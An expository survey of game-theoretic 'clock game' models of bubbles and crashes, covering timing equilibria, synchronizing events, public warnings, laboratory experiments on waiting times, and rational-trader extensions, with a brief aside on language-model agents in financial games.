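The wait is shorter in the limit than in any finite group. The 2006 version of the paper proves this, and the 2008 working paper explains why, but a sentence in the paragraph before that explanation mistakenly states the opposite. The closing slide of Brunnermeier and Morgan's talk contains the same error, listing the number of key players among the things that increase delay.

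The six traders wait longer after their signals than a large crowd does, but their bubble is shorter on average. The third of six signals arrives on average 38.6 days after the turning point, whereas it takes 45 days for half of a large crowd to receive theirs. Once each group's wait is added, the price falls after about 61.5 days on average with six traders and after 64.5 days with the crowd. The small group's bubble also varies much more in length from one game to the next, because six random signals can bunch together or spread out.

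### When many traders share the same news

Some markets have many traders but few sources of news. Brunnermeier and Morgan imagine one group of investors who rely on the *Wall Street Journal* and another who rely on a nightly business programme. Everyone in a group hears the news at the same moment, and no individual is large enough to affect the price. Suppose there are six groups of equal size and the price falls once three of them have sold.

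This game has many equilibria. With the 90-day window, any common wait from 8.5 to 22.9 days is one of them. Just before a trader's group sells, three of the other five groups would have to sell for her to be too late. Just after it sells, two would be enough, because her own group has taken one of the three places, so the danger of being too late jumps at that moment. For waits within this range, the danger before the jump is too low to justify selling ahead of her group, and the danger after it is too high to justify staying in, so she sells when her group does.

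The upper end of the range is the waiting time of six single traders with three places, and the lower end is their waiting time with two. As the number of groups grows, both ends of the range approach the crowd's waiting time of 19.5 days. All the traders would prefer the longest wait, but a trader cannot achieve it by holding on alone if everyone else in her group sells after 8.5 days.

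## Allowing for visible moves and public news

In both versions of the game so far, traders cannot see one another sell. That may be realistic for an anonymous market, but everyone can see a rival launch a product. Brunnermeier and Morgan therefore solved the small-group game again, changing only one rule so that every player learns of each sale an instant after it happens.

### What the first sale reveals

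Suppose that in Ruth's game, with its 50-day window and signals on days 134, 141, 150, 163, 170 and 178, each trader plans to wait 7.7 days after her signal, provided nobody has sold by then. The trader who heard on day 134 sells late on day 141, at a price of 17.0. The other five know the plan, so they can count back to her signal on day 134. The turning point came no later than that, so the true value is at most 14.6, the price on day 134. All five now know that the share is overpriced, although four of them, including Ruth, have not had their own signals yet.

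Each trader also knows that the others saw the same sale and made the same calculation. Brunnermeier and Morgan compare the sale to the father's announcement to the muddy children. A trader who had already received her signal learns little new about the share, but the overpricing is now common knowledge.

Five traders are left, and only two can sell at the high price. They are in the same position as after the stock exchange's announcement, so each tries to sell before the others and all five sell immediately. A random draw gives two of them 17.0, and the other three get 13.5. They still can't tell which day from 84 to 134 was the turning point, but they don't need to know that to decide when to sell.

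The 2006 version of the paper reaches the same result by backward induction, which works here because everyone knows after the first sale a date by which the game must end.

All this assumes that the first seller acted on a signal. Brunnermeier and Morgan considered a case in which each of the six players has a 2.4 percent chance of selling by mistake before the turning point. When sales are visible, one mistaken sale leads the other five players to sell, and about 14 percent of games end this way. When sales are hidden, it takes three mistaken sales to end the game, which happens in about 0.03 percent of games.

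### How long the first seller waits

A trader who has seen no sale must now worry about any of the other five selling, rather than the third of them. If one does, she joins the rush and has a two-in-five chance of getting the high price anyway. She should sell when

h × [(I − K)/(I − 1)] × E[B] = g.

Here h is the chance per day that another trader makes the first sale. The fraction in brackets is the chance of losing the draw that follows, three in five for this group. The table compares this with the game in which moves are hidden. The bubble sizes are averages for the case that matters to her, in which the rival she fears heard at the same moment she did.

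| | 50-day window, hidden | 50-day window, visible | 90-day window, hidden | 90-day window, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per day of missing the high price | 4.5% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Bubble when she hears | 39% | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| Bubble she will risk | 45% | 27% | 74% | 49% |
| Wait | 4.8 days | 7.7 days | 22.9 days | 18.5 days |

When players can see each other sell, waiting is more dangerous, so a player will accept only a smaller bubble. But if nobody has sold by the time she is due to, she must have been the first to hear, and the turning point was probably recent. The bubble then starts from a smaller size and takes longer to reach her limit. With a 50-day window the second effect is stronger, so the first seller waits longer than she would if moves were hidden, but with a 90-day window she waits less.

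Brunnermeier and Morgan give a wait of about 14 days for the 90-day window, compared with 23 when moves are hidden, and say the order of the two waits reverses at a window of 59.8 days. Those figures come from a closed formula that does not match the condition they derived just before it. The formula puts the chance of losing the draw at two in three, which would be right if six traders, rather than five, were competing for the two remaining places. With the right chance, the wait is 18.5 days and the order reverses at a window of about 76 days. The correction does not change the qualitative result that visibility can lengthen or shorten the first seller's wait.

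Making moves visible shortens the bubble in both cases shown here. With the 90-day window, the first of six signals arrives on average 13 days after the turning point, so the rush comes after about 31 days, compared with 61.5 when moves are hidden. With the 50-day window, it comes after 15 days instead of 26.

Group size matters far more than before. These waits assume a 90-day window and that half the group must sell to end the game.

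| Traders | First seller's wait, visible moves | Wait, hidden moves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.8 days | 24.4 days |
| 6 | 18.5 days | 22.9 days |
| 12 | 8.5 days | 21.3 days |
| 60 | 1.5 days | 19.9 days |
| Very large crowd | 0 | 19.5 days |

In a very large crowd, somebody hears an instant after the first trader does. If everyone planned to wait a day before selling, the first trader would know that a rival was due to sell immediately after her and set off the rush. She would have almost nothing to gain by staying past her selling date, and a lot to lose. The same is true of any shorter wait, so she sells as soon as she hears and the bubble never starts. Brunnermeier and Morgan regard this as a peculiarity of assuming a crowd, since a few large players who can see one another's moves still wait.

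If whole groups of traders share a news source, as with the newspaper readers, any common wait from zero up to the single trader's wait can be an equilibrium. The game ends once a trader's group has sold, so she gains nothing by waiting longer than the group does, however early it sells.

### When unrelated news triggers a joint sale

Abreu and Brunnermeier kept individual sales hidden but studied how public news would affect traders. Dates that everyone can foresee make no difference, because traders would try to sell just before them. An unexpected public event lets traders move together, even if it has nothing to do with the value of the stock. A public event that lets players do this is called a *synchronizing event*.

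Suppose the traders treat a hailstorm in New York as a cue to sell. Hailstorms arrive at random, and Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that only traders who have known about the bubble for some minimum time, say ten days, are watchful enough to notice the cue. They also assume that hailstorms are so rare that the fear of one doesn't justify selling beforehand. In their *responsive equilibrium*, each trader expects all the other watchful traders to sell whenever it hails, so she sells too. Joining the sale costs her nothing if the price holds, because trading is free in this part of the model and she can buy back at once for what she was paid.

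In the crowd with the 90-day window, half must sell to bring the price down. If the turning point is day 130 and hail is rare enough, traders who see none still wait about 19.5 days, and the price falls on day 194.5. But if it hails on day 188, everyone who heard by day 178, or 53 percent of the crowd, wants to be out. The price falls that day, about six days early, although nobody has learned anything new about the stock. News can therefore move prices by much more than its content would justify.

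In another equilibrium, everyone ignores hail, since no single trader has a reason to react to it if the others don't. Traders then behave exactly as they did without events. They may also respond to only some kinds of news, or change which kinds they respond to. Abreu and Brunnermeier give the example of US trade figures, which moved the market in the 1980s but which traders ignored in the late 1990s, when they closely followed the statements of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They compare this to Keynes's newspaper contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

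The theory does not predict which events traders will treat as cues, so this part of it is very hard to refute. After a crash, one can nearly always find an event that might have set it off. If news comes out and no crash follows, one can say that traders were ignoring that kind of news.

### When a joint sale fails

Suppose instead that the hail comes on day 170. The traders who heard by day 160 are now out of the market, including those who sold before the hail. They are only a third of all the traders, so the price holds.

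Everyone can infer from the failed sale that the turning point came after day 115. If it had come by then, half the crowd would have heard by day 160 and the sale would have succeeded. Before the storm, the traders could rule out only dates up to about day 105. The turning point was later than many of them had feared, so the share is worth more.

The next traders due to sell heard just after day 160 and will hold until about day 179.5. Until then, only another event could bring the price down, so everyone who has sold buys back in, even those who sold long before the storm. The failed sale lets them all return together, whereas without public news nobody would go back first.

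For nine and a half days the whole crowd holds the stock again, and the price rises by another 21 percent. Then the traders who took part in the failed sale leave again, and selling continues as it would have without the storm. The price still falls on day 194.5 unless another event brings it down sooner. A failed attack therefore strengthens the bubble for a while, but in this model it never makes the bubble last longer than it would have with no event.

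### When the price itself drops

A sudden fall in price is a cue that every trader sees. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's version, the less careful buyers occasionally lose confidence and will pay only a lower price, say 95 instead of 100. If too few of the careful traders sell, the buyers regain their confidence and the price goes straight back to 100.

A trader who joins this sale at 95 loses 5 if she is wrong, because she has to buy back at 100. If the bubble is 60 percent of the price and she is sure to get 95, selling pays only if the chance of a crash is above about one in twelve. So only traders who have known about the bubble for long enough will sell. If they make up half the crowd, a small drop becomes a full crash. Otherwise the price rebounds, and everyone learns that the turning point came later than it might have, as after the hailstorm on day 170.

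The rebound also makes traders more cautious at the next drop. Traders who have just seen an attack fail know that few more people have learned of the bubble since, so they will risk selling again only once they have known about it for longer. If the second drop comes soon enough after the first, nobody sells. The second drop would have been more dangerous if everyone had ignored the first. A failed attack therefore makes the price safer for a time, for reasons unrelated to the stock's value.

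### When a public warning works

Everybody hears an official warning, and unlike hail, it is supposed to depend on the turning point. Asako and Ueda (2014), in *The Boy Who Cried Bubble*, asked why such warnings so often fail. Their examples include the banker Paul Warburg's warning about US stock prices in February 1929, Greenspan's remark about irrational exuberance in December 1996, and the Bank of Japan's concerns in the summer of 1986, all of which were followed by further price rises.

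The simplified model has two groups of traders. The early group gets its signal at the turning point, and the late group gets it some time afterwards, say 30 days. The early group is smaller but big enough to bring the price down by selling. A trader who gets a signal doesn't know which group she is in. If she thinks she has a good enough chance of being early, she will wait, even though late traders always lose out. With a growth rate of 2 percent a day and a 40 percent chance of being early, she can wait as long as 40 days.

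Now suppose the authorities always issue a warning exactly 35 days after the turning point, and everyone knows this. Early traders would see it 35 days after their signals and late traders only five days after theirs. The late traders would realise they were late and sell immediately. The early traders would expect that and do the same. With everyone selling at once, nobody gets the high price, so traders plan to sell before the warning is due. The bubble therefore bursts earlier, before the authorities can issue the warning.

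Traders can work out the date of the turning point from a warning on such a strict schedule, so the warning works as well as the stock exchange's announcement in the example of the six traders. But the schedule does not have to be exact. Asako and Ueda also tried a warning that could come on either of two dates after the turning point, and the bubble still burst as soon as the warning was issued, if not before. It bursts because late traders can sometimes work out that they are late, which requires the earliest possible date of the warning to depend on the turning point.

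A more realistic warning is most likely to come around the turning point but might come at any time, including long before anything is wrong. Late traders can then never be sure that they are late, so the warning does not stop the bubble immediately. It only changes the odds. Take a trader who gets her signal on day 150 and would otherwise put her chance of being early at 40 percent. In Asako and Ueda's model,

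chance of being early = 1/[1 + 1.5 × e × (1 − 1/5)^n],

where 1.5 is the odds of being late without a warning, 5 is the number of 30-day periods before her signal, and n is the number before the warning. A warning on day 60 lowers her chance of being early to 28 percent, because it suggests that the turning point came well before her signal. A warning on day 180 raises it to 48 percent. In the equilibrium that Asako and Ueda construct, an early warning therefore shortens the bubble and a late one lengthens it.

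If everyone knew that the authorities would issue a warning on day 0 whatever happened, the warning would contain no information, so warning as early as possible is not necessarily best. Asako and Ueda conclude that avoiding false alarms matters more than avoiding delay, because the possibility of a false alarm lets late traders hope that they are early.

The model shows how a sincere and widely heard warning could fail, but the historical examples are weak evidence for it. Prices kept rising in all of them, so they cannot show how often warnings work. The model also takes the timing of warnings as given, and an authority that wanted to protect its reputation might behave quite differently from one that warned at random around the right date.

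### Telling a cascade from a common cause

A *cascade* is a run of moves in which players act because they have seen earlier moves, as in the rush after a visible first sale. Moves within a few days of one another do not always form a cascade. In the joint sale after a hailstorm, the traders are all reacting to the hail, and they would sell even if they could not see one another.

Neither Brunnermeier and Morgan nor Abreu and Brunnermeier set out a test for telling the two apart, but their models suggest a procedure:

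1. Find out when each player committed to her move. If she did so before she could have seen the earlier move, she was not responding to it. For anything that takes months to prepare, the date of the decision matters more than the date of the launch.
2. Look for news that reached several players at about the same time, and work out how close together their moves would have been without any copying. In the hidden-move game with six traders, narrowing the window from 90 days to 50 nearly halves the average gap between planned sales, although nobody is copying anyone.
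3. Compare the moves with a similar case in which players got their news in the same way but could not see one another. If the moves are just as close together there, visibility is not the cause. Brunnermeier and Morgan made this comparison in the laboratory by keeping the 90-day window and changing only whether subjects could see sales.
4. Look for players who moved without a reason of their own. In a cascade, Ruth sells on day 141, nine days before her signal. If she were reacting only to her own news, she would still be holding.
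5. Look for first moves that happened by accident. If the others follow a sale that somebody made by mistake, and no public news arrived at the same time, they are probably responding to the sale.

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely compare a case with a matching one in which moves were hidden, and they seldom know what private news each player had. Without that evidence, the dates of decisions can rule out a cascade but cannot establish one, even if the moves came in the right order.

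## Comparing the predictions with laboratory behaviour

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the turning point, knows when each player gets her signal, and can hide or show moves. Three groups of economists have run clock games in the laboratory. Most subjects waited after the signal, as the theory predicts, and the waits changed in roughly the predicted directions when the rules changed. The lengths of the waits matched the predictions much less well.

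### The Berkeley sessions

Brunnermeier and Morgan ran 16 sessions at Berkeley in 2003, each with 12 undergraduates, for a total of 192. Each session had 45 rounds, all with the same group size, number of places and rates as Ruth's game. A period lasted about half a second. The students earned an average of $15.16, or about 34 cents a round.

The instructions described the game as selling an asset. When a student's signal arrived, the price on her screen changed colour and the computer showed her the asset's lowest and highest possible values, so she did not have to work them out.

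In the *baseline* treatment, the window of awareness was 90 periods and sales were hidden. The *compressed* treatment shortened the window to 50 periods. The *observable* treatment kept the 90-period window, but everyone in the market was informed of each sale.

Hiding the sales was difficult. In pilot sessions, students listened for mouse clicks to work out when others were selling. Brunnermeier and Morgan therefore had them sell by moving the pointer over a box without clicking. Many students kept the pointer next to the box so that they could sell quickly, and some sold by accident. The analysis leaves out sales in the first ten periods as obvious accidents, but later accidents can't be distinguished from deliberate sales. It also leaves out the first 20 rounds, when the students were still learning.

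### Predicted and measured timing

All figures in the table are in periods. The duration runs from the turning point to the third sale, and counts as zero if the third sale came before the turning point.

| | Baseline | Compressed | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Duration, measured | 43.3 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Wait, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| Wait, first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
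| Wait, second seller | 10.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Wait, third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 | – |
| Gap between sales, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap, first to second sale | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Gap, second to third sale | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

The shorter window shortened both the bubble and the waits. These differences are statistically significant even when each session counts as one observation, which is a strict test with only 16 sessions.

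The observable treatment gives good evidence of a cascade. The students' private news was just as spread out as in the baseline, but the gap between the first and second sales fell from 23.5 periods to 4.2, so the later sellers must have been reacting to the first sale. They were still slower than the theory predicts, perhaps because a student who saw an early sale had reason to suspect a mistaken click.

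The predictions of 14 and 28 periods for this treatment use the closed formula with the wrong chance of losing the draw. The corrected wait of 18.5 periods implies a duration of about 32, almost exactly the observed duration. The match is partly luck, because the first sellers waited only 6.6 periods. If they had also been the first to hear, the bubble would have lasted about 26 periods. Evidently some students who had heard earlier were still holding when a less patient one sold.

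Brunnermeier and Morgan expected the first seller to wait much less when sales were visible, but found no significant difference from the baseline. The corrected theory predicts a wait only about a fifth shorter. For a seven-period wait, that is a difference of about 1.4 periods, too small to detect reliably with ten sessions that varied as much as these did.

The predictions fail most clearly in the baseline, where the bubble lasted 43 periods instead of the predicted 62, and successful sellers waited 7 to 12 periods instead of the predicted 23. Part of the shortfall in waiting times comes from how they were measured.

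### The waits that nobody sees

A round ends at the third sale, so the experimenter never learns how long the other three players would have waited. These missing waits, called *censored* data, are not a random sample, because patient players are more likely to still be waiting when the round ends.

Suppose the six traders in Ruth's game, who hear on days 134, 141, 150, 163, 170 and 178, plan to wait 45, 8, 30, 5, 6 and 26 days respectively, an average of 20. The first three sales come on days 149, 168 and 176, from the traders who planned to wait 8, 5 and 6 days. Someone who looked only at completed sales would miss Ruth, who planned to sell on day 180, and would conclude that traders wait about six days.

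Censoring also helps to explain why the first seller in a round waited less than the second, and the second less than the third. In theory they should all wait equally long, but if people differ in patience, the first to sell will tend to be an impatient one.

Brunnermeier and Morgan leave beaten players out of their main figures. They tried to correct for this with a *Tobit* regression, which treats a beaten player's observed wait as a minimum and assumes that waits follow a bell curve. This raised the estimated wait to 17.3 periods in the baseline and 11.0 in the compressed treatment.

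With the correction, the baseline wait is closer to the predicted 23 periods, but the compressed wait is more than twice the predicted 5. In theory, widening the window from 50 to 90 periods should make the wait nearly five times as long, but the corrected estimates differ by a factor of 1.6. So the students waited longer when the window was wider, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. This discrepancy is easy to miss because the measured duration in the compressed treatment is close to the prediction.

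The 2008 paper also mislabels the t-statistics of the two estimates, 5.31 and 7.46, as standard errors. Standard errors that large would make the estimates impossible to tell apart. The 2006 version by Brunnermeier and Morgan labels the numbers as t-statistics, which implies standard errors of about 3.3 and 1.5. With these, the difference between the treatments is significant at the 5 percent level, but apparently not at the 1 percent level the paper reports.

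### Asking for the plan in advance

Kang (2010), in *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making*, objected that the Tobit method was circular because it assumed that the unseen waits centred on the equilibrium wait. This seems mistaken, since the regression estimates the centre from the data and produced 17 and 11 rather than the equilibrium values of 23 and 5. A better objection is that one bell curve poorly describes a group in which some people wait a long time and others sell before hearing anything.

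Kang's own solution was to avoid censoring altogether. Her 63 subjects, recruited from Caltech, UCLA and the area around UCLA, each played 100 rounds. Half of the rounds were *dynamic*, with the price rising every quarter of a second until the subject pressed a key. In the other half, the *static* rounds, subjects saw at the start when their signal would arrive and chose a selling date without time pressure. Their choices were recorded even if their rivals sold first.

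The rivals were five computer players that always waited 21 periods, the equilibrium wait for Kang's parameters (4 percent growth, a 2.5 percent chance of the turning point in each period, and a 60-period window). The subjects knew that the rivals followed a fixed strategy but not what it was. This ruled out the possibility that subjects sold early only because they expected other humans to.

In the static rounds, the subjects planned to wait 19.2 periods on average, close to the predicted 21, but individual plans varied widely. The typical plan was nearly 19 periods away from 21 in the first half of the experiment and still about 14 away in the second. The UCLA subjects averaged 20.8 periods, almost exactly as predicted, but they differed from one another about twice as much as the Caltech subjects, who averaged 16.8.

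The prediction of 21 periods is also too low for some rounds because, as in the earlier versions of the game, a player who hears very early should wait longer. Against rivals who always wait 21 periods, the best wait after a signal in period 30 is about 32 periods. The best wait falls to 21 periods only for signals from period 60 onwards, and nearly half of all signals come before that. Averaged over all signals, the best wait is about 25 periods, and Kang's subjects waited roughly a quarter less than that.

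Selling early did help subjects get the high price more often. If everyone had waited equally long, a subject would have got it in about half of the rounds. Kang's subjects got it in 57 percent, but at lower prices than they could have got by waiting.

### Does waiting make people anxious?

Static and dynamic rounds are the same game in theory, but for signals with the same arrival time, Kang's subjects waited about 2.7 periods longer in static rounds. That is only 0.7 seconds of play, but the price grows by 11 percent in that time. The difference shrank with practice but did not disappear.

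Kang, Ray and Camerer (2010), in *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, reported the same pattern in two subject pools, probably the same ones used in the thesis. They proposed that anxiety builds up after the signal while players also learn from experience. A model with both features can reproduce the short waits, the even shorter waits after late signals, and the difference between dynamic and static play. Because the model was designed with these facts in view, it needs a separate test.

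In 2018, Kang and Camerer measured anxiety through skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, and found that this measure was associated with how long people waited. This makes the explanation more plausible but does not establish that anxiety made anyone sell. Excitement also makes people sweat, and the money at stake grows as a player waits.

Alternatively, people may think less clearly when they have to decide every quarter of a second, or they may want to know the outcome sooner. Ordinary boredom is a less likely explanation, because selling early did not end the round in Kang's experiment, where at least two of the computer players still had to sell.

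People do not always hurry when they play in real time. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone agrees to buy. Kang cites experiments from the 1980s in which bidders in these auctions waited longer than their bids in equivalent sealed-bid auctions implied. The experimenters suggested that the bidders enjoyed the suspense, and some of Kang's subjects said something similar. She proposed varying the speed of the clock, or making subjects anxious in the static rounds too. Either change would show more about the cause than comparing the same two formats again.

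### Selling early because it is getting late

According to the theory, after the early part of the game a player should wait the same time no matter when her signal comes. In all three sets of experiments, people waited less when the signal came late. In the Berkeley baseline, when the turning point came 50 periods later, the third seller waited about six periods less. With the compressed window, the difference was about two periods.

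Some of this effect is sensible, because players who hear very early should wait longer. In Kang's game, this should shorten the average wait by about a tenth of a period for each period the signal is delayed. The measured shortening was 0.37 of a period at UCLA and 0.21 at Caltech, so most of the effect at UCLA and about half at Caltech remains unexplained.

Some students did not wait for the signal. Kang re-analysed the Berkeley baseline data and found that 452 of the 1,507 successful sales came at or before the seller's signal. In more than 10 percent of the baseline rounds that Brunnermeier and Morgan analysed, three students sold before the turning point, so no bubble formed. Accidental sales are unlikely to explain this, because three would have to happen in the same round. Leaving out those rounds would raise the average duration from 43 to at least 48 periods, still well short of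 62.

Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some students sold once the price reached a level that satisfied them. If the value keeps growing for long enough, the price will reach such a target before the signal arrives. After the experiment, most students also described their strategy as waiting for the price to rise by a certain amount after the signal. If they thought in units rather than percentages, they would wait less time after late signals. A rise of 3 units takes about 23 periods from a price of 5, but only about 9 periods from a price of 15.

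Subjects may also have misunderstood the turning point, a possibility Brunnermeier and Morgan raised in 2006. The chance that the value stops growing is the same in every period, but after a long run of growth a stop may feel overdue. Kang suggested testing this by drawing the turning point from a fixed range of dates, so that a stop does become more likely as time passes.

Risk aversion might also matter, since the sums at stake grow as the game goes on and the equilibrium is derived for players who are indifferent to risk. Kang had separate measures of risk attitude for only 13 of her Caltech subjects, too few to settle the question. The more risk-averse ones seemed to shorten their waits more after late signals, but the relationship was weak and became statistically significant only after she removed one outlier.

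### When everyone hears at once

Brunnermeier and Morgan varied how far apart the private signals were. They did not test the more basic claim that nobody would wait if the turning point were common knowledge.

Asako, Funaki and colleagues (2017) tested this claim in *(A)symmetric Information Bubbles* with 210 students at Waseda University in Japan. The students played in groups of five, and only three players in each group could get the high price. The price grew by 5 percent a period, and each period there was a 5 percent chance that the value would stop growing. A round ended no later than 20 periods after the turning point.

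In the sessions with private signals, three players got their signal at the turning point and the other two got theirs either two or five periods later. No player knew whether her signal was early or late. In the sessions with a public signal, all five players got it at the turning point and learned the asset's true value.

With a public signal, the theory here allows a wait of up to two periods rather than predicting exactly zero, because selling one whole period earlier means giving up some growth. For private signals, the table gives the longest equilibrium waits in a large crowd, and players in a group of five should tend to wait somewhat longer. The measured waits are averages, in periods, corrected for censoring by a method similar to Tobit.

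| Signal | Longest wait in theory | First 14 rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Private, late players hear 2 periods later | 4 | 5.6 | – |
| Private, late players hear 5 periods later | 12 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

In the first 14 rounds, students with a public signal waited about 1.5 periods longer than those with private signals five periods apart, although the theory predicts the opposite. The beginners knew that everyone had the same information, but apparently they were not convinced that everyone would act on it.

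The result reversed with practice. Students with a public signal waited about 10 periods in their first round, but only one or two by about round 25. Asako and colleagues compare this to the laboratory stock markets of Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), where bubbles also appeared even though the theory ruled them out, but tended to disappear as traders gained experience.

With private signals, Asako and colleagues found no comparable learning and describe the waits as stable. That is a little too strong, since the corrected average wait for signals five periods apart fell from 6.0 to 4.2 periods. The later figure comes from a single session, so its students may have been less patient from the start. The reversal between public and private signals also depends on one long session of each kind, each with 30 students.

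Asako and colleagues conclude that bubbles with public signals are a mistake made by inexperienced players, while those with private signals are an equilibrium that persists as players gain experience. The evidence for the claim about public signals is stronger. If the students had been playing the longest equilibrium waits, moving the private signals from two periods apart to five should have tripled the wait, but it rose only from 5.6 periods to 6.0. Like the Berkeley students, they hardly adjusted to how spread out the news was. A stable habit of waiting about six periods would fit these results as well as equilibrium play does.

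The result of the previous round also influenced when students sold. In several treatments, a student who had sold in time waited about 0.5 to 0.7 of a period longer in the next round, although her earlier success gave her no information about the new turning point.

Mouse clicks also leaked information at Waseda. Students had to click "sell" or "not sell" in every period, even after they had sold, so that a click would not reveal a sale. But one student in the first session said that he had worked out the turning point from the sound. Players who had just received their signals paused to think while the others clicked at once, so the clicks were no longer simultaneous. Even this faint cue could make private signals partly public. Students used silent mice from the third session onwards.

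### How far the results carry

Clock games are rare outside the laboratory, and few people gain the experience of playing one 25 times. The first rounds at Waseda may therefore be a better guide to behaviour there than the last. If so, a public announcement might not end a bubble as quickly as backward induction predicts.

The stakes in these experiments were small. A Berkeley student who was beaten to the high price typically lost a few cents, which gave little reason to correct a mistake. Higher stakes would not necessarily bring the waits closer to the prediction, because players who dislike risk or become anxious might sell even sooner. Most of the subjects were students, so the results do not show whether fund managers would play better.

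Brunnermeier and Morgan acknowledge that the trading story could affect the results. A message that the price is above its true value sounds like advice to sell, while a message that a product is ready for launch might not sound like advice to launch it. All three sets of experiments used a market, so they cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of the payoffs.

At Berkeley, the program was supposed to form new groups at random after each round. According to Kang, it instead made one group of the first six students to log back in and another of the last six. Fast students could therefore have kept playing one another, which would make 45 separate games more like one long game. Brunnermeier and Morgan looked for signs of coordination and found none.

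Kang's computer players avoid this problem but may change how people behave. Christoph March reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally against them than against other people. Kang's results may therefore fit the theory somewhat better than results from human opponents would. Her subjects still sold too soon and waited less after late signals, so impatient human rivals cannot fully explain either pattern.

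No published clock-game experiment appears to have used AI agents as players. The closest studies put language models into other financial games. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) has them play depositors in a bank run, creditors deciding whether to renew a loan, and backers of a crowdfunding project. In each round, an agent receives a description of the game's state after the previous round and replies with a decision. *Machine Spirits* (2026) studies speculation by language models in asset markets.

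The human results may not apply to such agents. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports in its title that language models behave differently from people in laboratory-style markets. A clock game with AI players would be cheap to run, and it could repeat Kang's comparison by asking some agents to choose a selling date in advance and others to decide each period whether to sell. Bodily arousal, such as sweating palms, could not explain any difference between the two groups.

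## Checking the bubble model's assumptions and the market evidence

Laboratory subjects faced a price that rose on schedule whatever they did, but prices in a real market rise because somebody pays more. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, less careful buyers pay the higher prices. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, lists the usual criticisms of bubble models, including that they need irrational people and prices that hardly react to selling.

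### A market with only rational traders

Doblas-Madrid rebuilt the model without the careless buyers, and *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) sets out a simple version. In every period, each trader receives new income, which grows at a steady rate. A random fifth of the traders, say, suddenly need cash and sell all their shares. The rest want as many shares as they can get, but they can't borrow, so they spend only the income they have just received. The price is the money bid divided by the number of shares on offer, so it rises at the same rate as incomes.

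Rational traders who only speculate cannot all expect to profit from one another. The people who need cash solve this problem because they have a reason to trade that is unrelated to the bubble.

The traders belong to groups, each with its own signal about when the price will overtake the true value. They place their orders before they see the price. When the first group sells, the price is slightly lower than expected, and everybody works out when it overtook the true value. In the next period the price drops to the true value, so only the first group sells before the drop.

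Waiting is much riskier when the price reveals the first sale. One period before she plans to sell, a trader knows that either her own group is first, or the group just ahead of hers is first and is selling now. The two are almost equally likely, so she faces about an even chance of a crash. If the turning point has a 1 percent chance of arriving each period, Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's condition implies that waiting even one period after the signal pays only if the price grows by more than 60 percent a period. If the price grows by 2 percent a period, everyone sells as soon as they get the signal.

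The full 2012 model avoids this by adding noise. Prices fluctuate for ordinary reasons, so traders cannot easily tell whether a small dip means somebody has started to sell. The noise hides early sales, as the careless buyers did in the original model, and gives each trader a better chance of selling before the crash.

Unlike the original, the rational version doesn't have a single equilibrium. Without noise, any common wait from zero up to a maximum can be an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to stay once her own group sells, as with traders who read the same newspaper. The rebuilt model therefore supports the claim that rational people can ride a bubble, but not Abreu and Brunnermeier's formula for how long.

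Buyers in this model end up holding overpriced shares partly because they cannot withdraw an order after seeing the price. In *Rational Expectations Fools' Bubbles* (2026), Araujo and Doblas-Madrid replaced that rule with ordinary market clearing. Traders in their model are uncertain about several things at once, which is enough to stop backward induction.

The steadily growing incomes also had to come from somewhere, and Doblas-Madrid and Lansing's *Credit-Fuelled Bubbles* (2016) proposed borrowing. Traders pledge their shares as security for loans, so a higher price lets them borrow more and bid the price up further. Looser lending limits and lower interest rates produce bigger bubbles. Lenders in this model always get their money back, so traders cannot pass their losses on to them.

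### When value and price grow at different rates

Critics also complained that these bubbles require prices that can grow at extraordinary rates forever, since every buyer hopes to resell at a higher price. Doblas-Madrid (2016), in *A finite model of riding bubbles*, showed that endless growth is unnecessary if how long a trader waits to sell depends on what she learns from her signal about the true value.

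Araujo and Doblas-Madrid derived the turning point instead of assuming it. Their asset pays a single dividend on an unknown date, and the size of the dividend depends on that date. Each trader gets a private signal about the date. The turning point is the first period in which the price exceeds the present value of the dividend.

If dividends grow with the date at the same rate as incomes, the payment always comes the same number of periods after the turning point. Abreu and Brunnermeier's fixed last date amounts to this assumption, so their model is the borderline case between two others.

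If dividends grow faster than incomes, a late dividend is so large that the price never catches up with it. In Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's example, the dividend cannot come before period 100, and no bubble can form if it comes in period 200 or later. The longest possible ride is 100 periods for a trader whose signal points to period 100, 50 for a signal pointing to period 150, and only one for a signal pointing to period 199. The example has no noise, so rides of more than a few periods require the price to roughly double every period. People in the laboratory also waited less after late signals, but their game kept the original assumption, so dividends growing faster than incomes cannot be the reason.

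If dividends grow more slowly than incomes, there is no upper limit on how long traders can ride the bubble. In the extreme case, the asset never pays anything, as with many cryptocurrencies, and everybody knows from the start that it is worthless. A bubble can still last if there is no latest date by which it must end and the price grows fast enough to make up for the risk of losing everything. The traders' private signals are then only about when the bubble will end. The stock exchange's announcement, which would have ended the six traders' game at once, would make no difference here. So common knowledge that an asset is overpriced does not rule out every kind of bubble.

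### Waiting without staggered news

Matsushima's *Effects of Reputation in Bubbles and Crashes* (2008) removes the private signals. All the traders know from the start that the price is too high, and a single sale bursts the bubble. They still wait, because each thinks there is a small chance that a rival is so caught up in the enthusiasm that he will never sell first.

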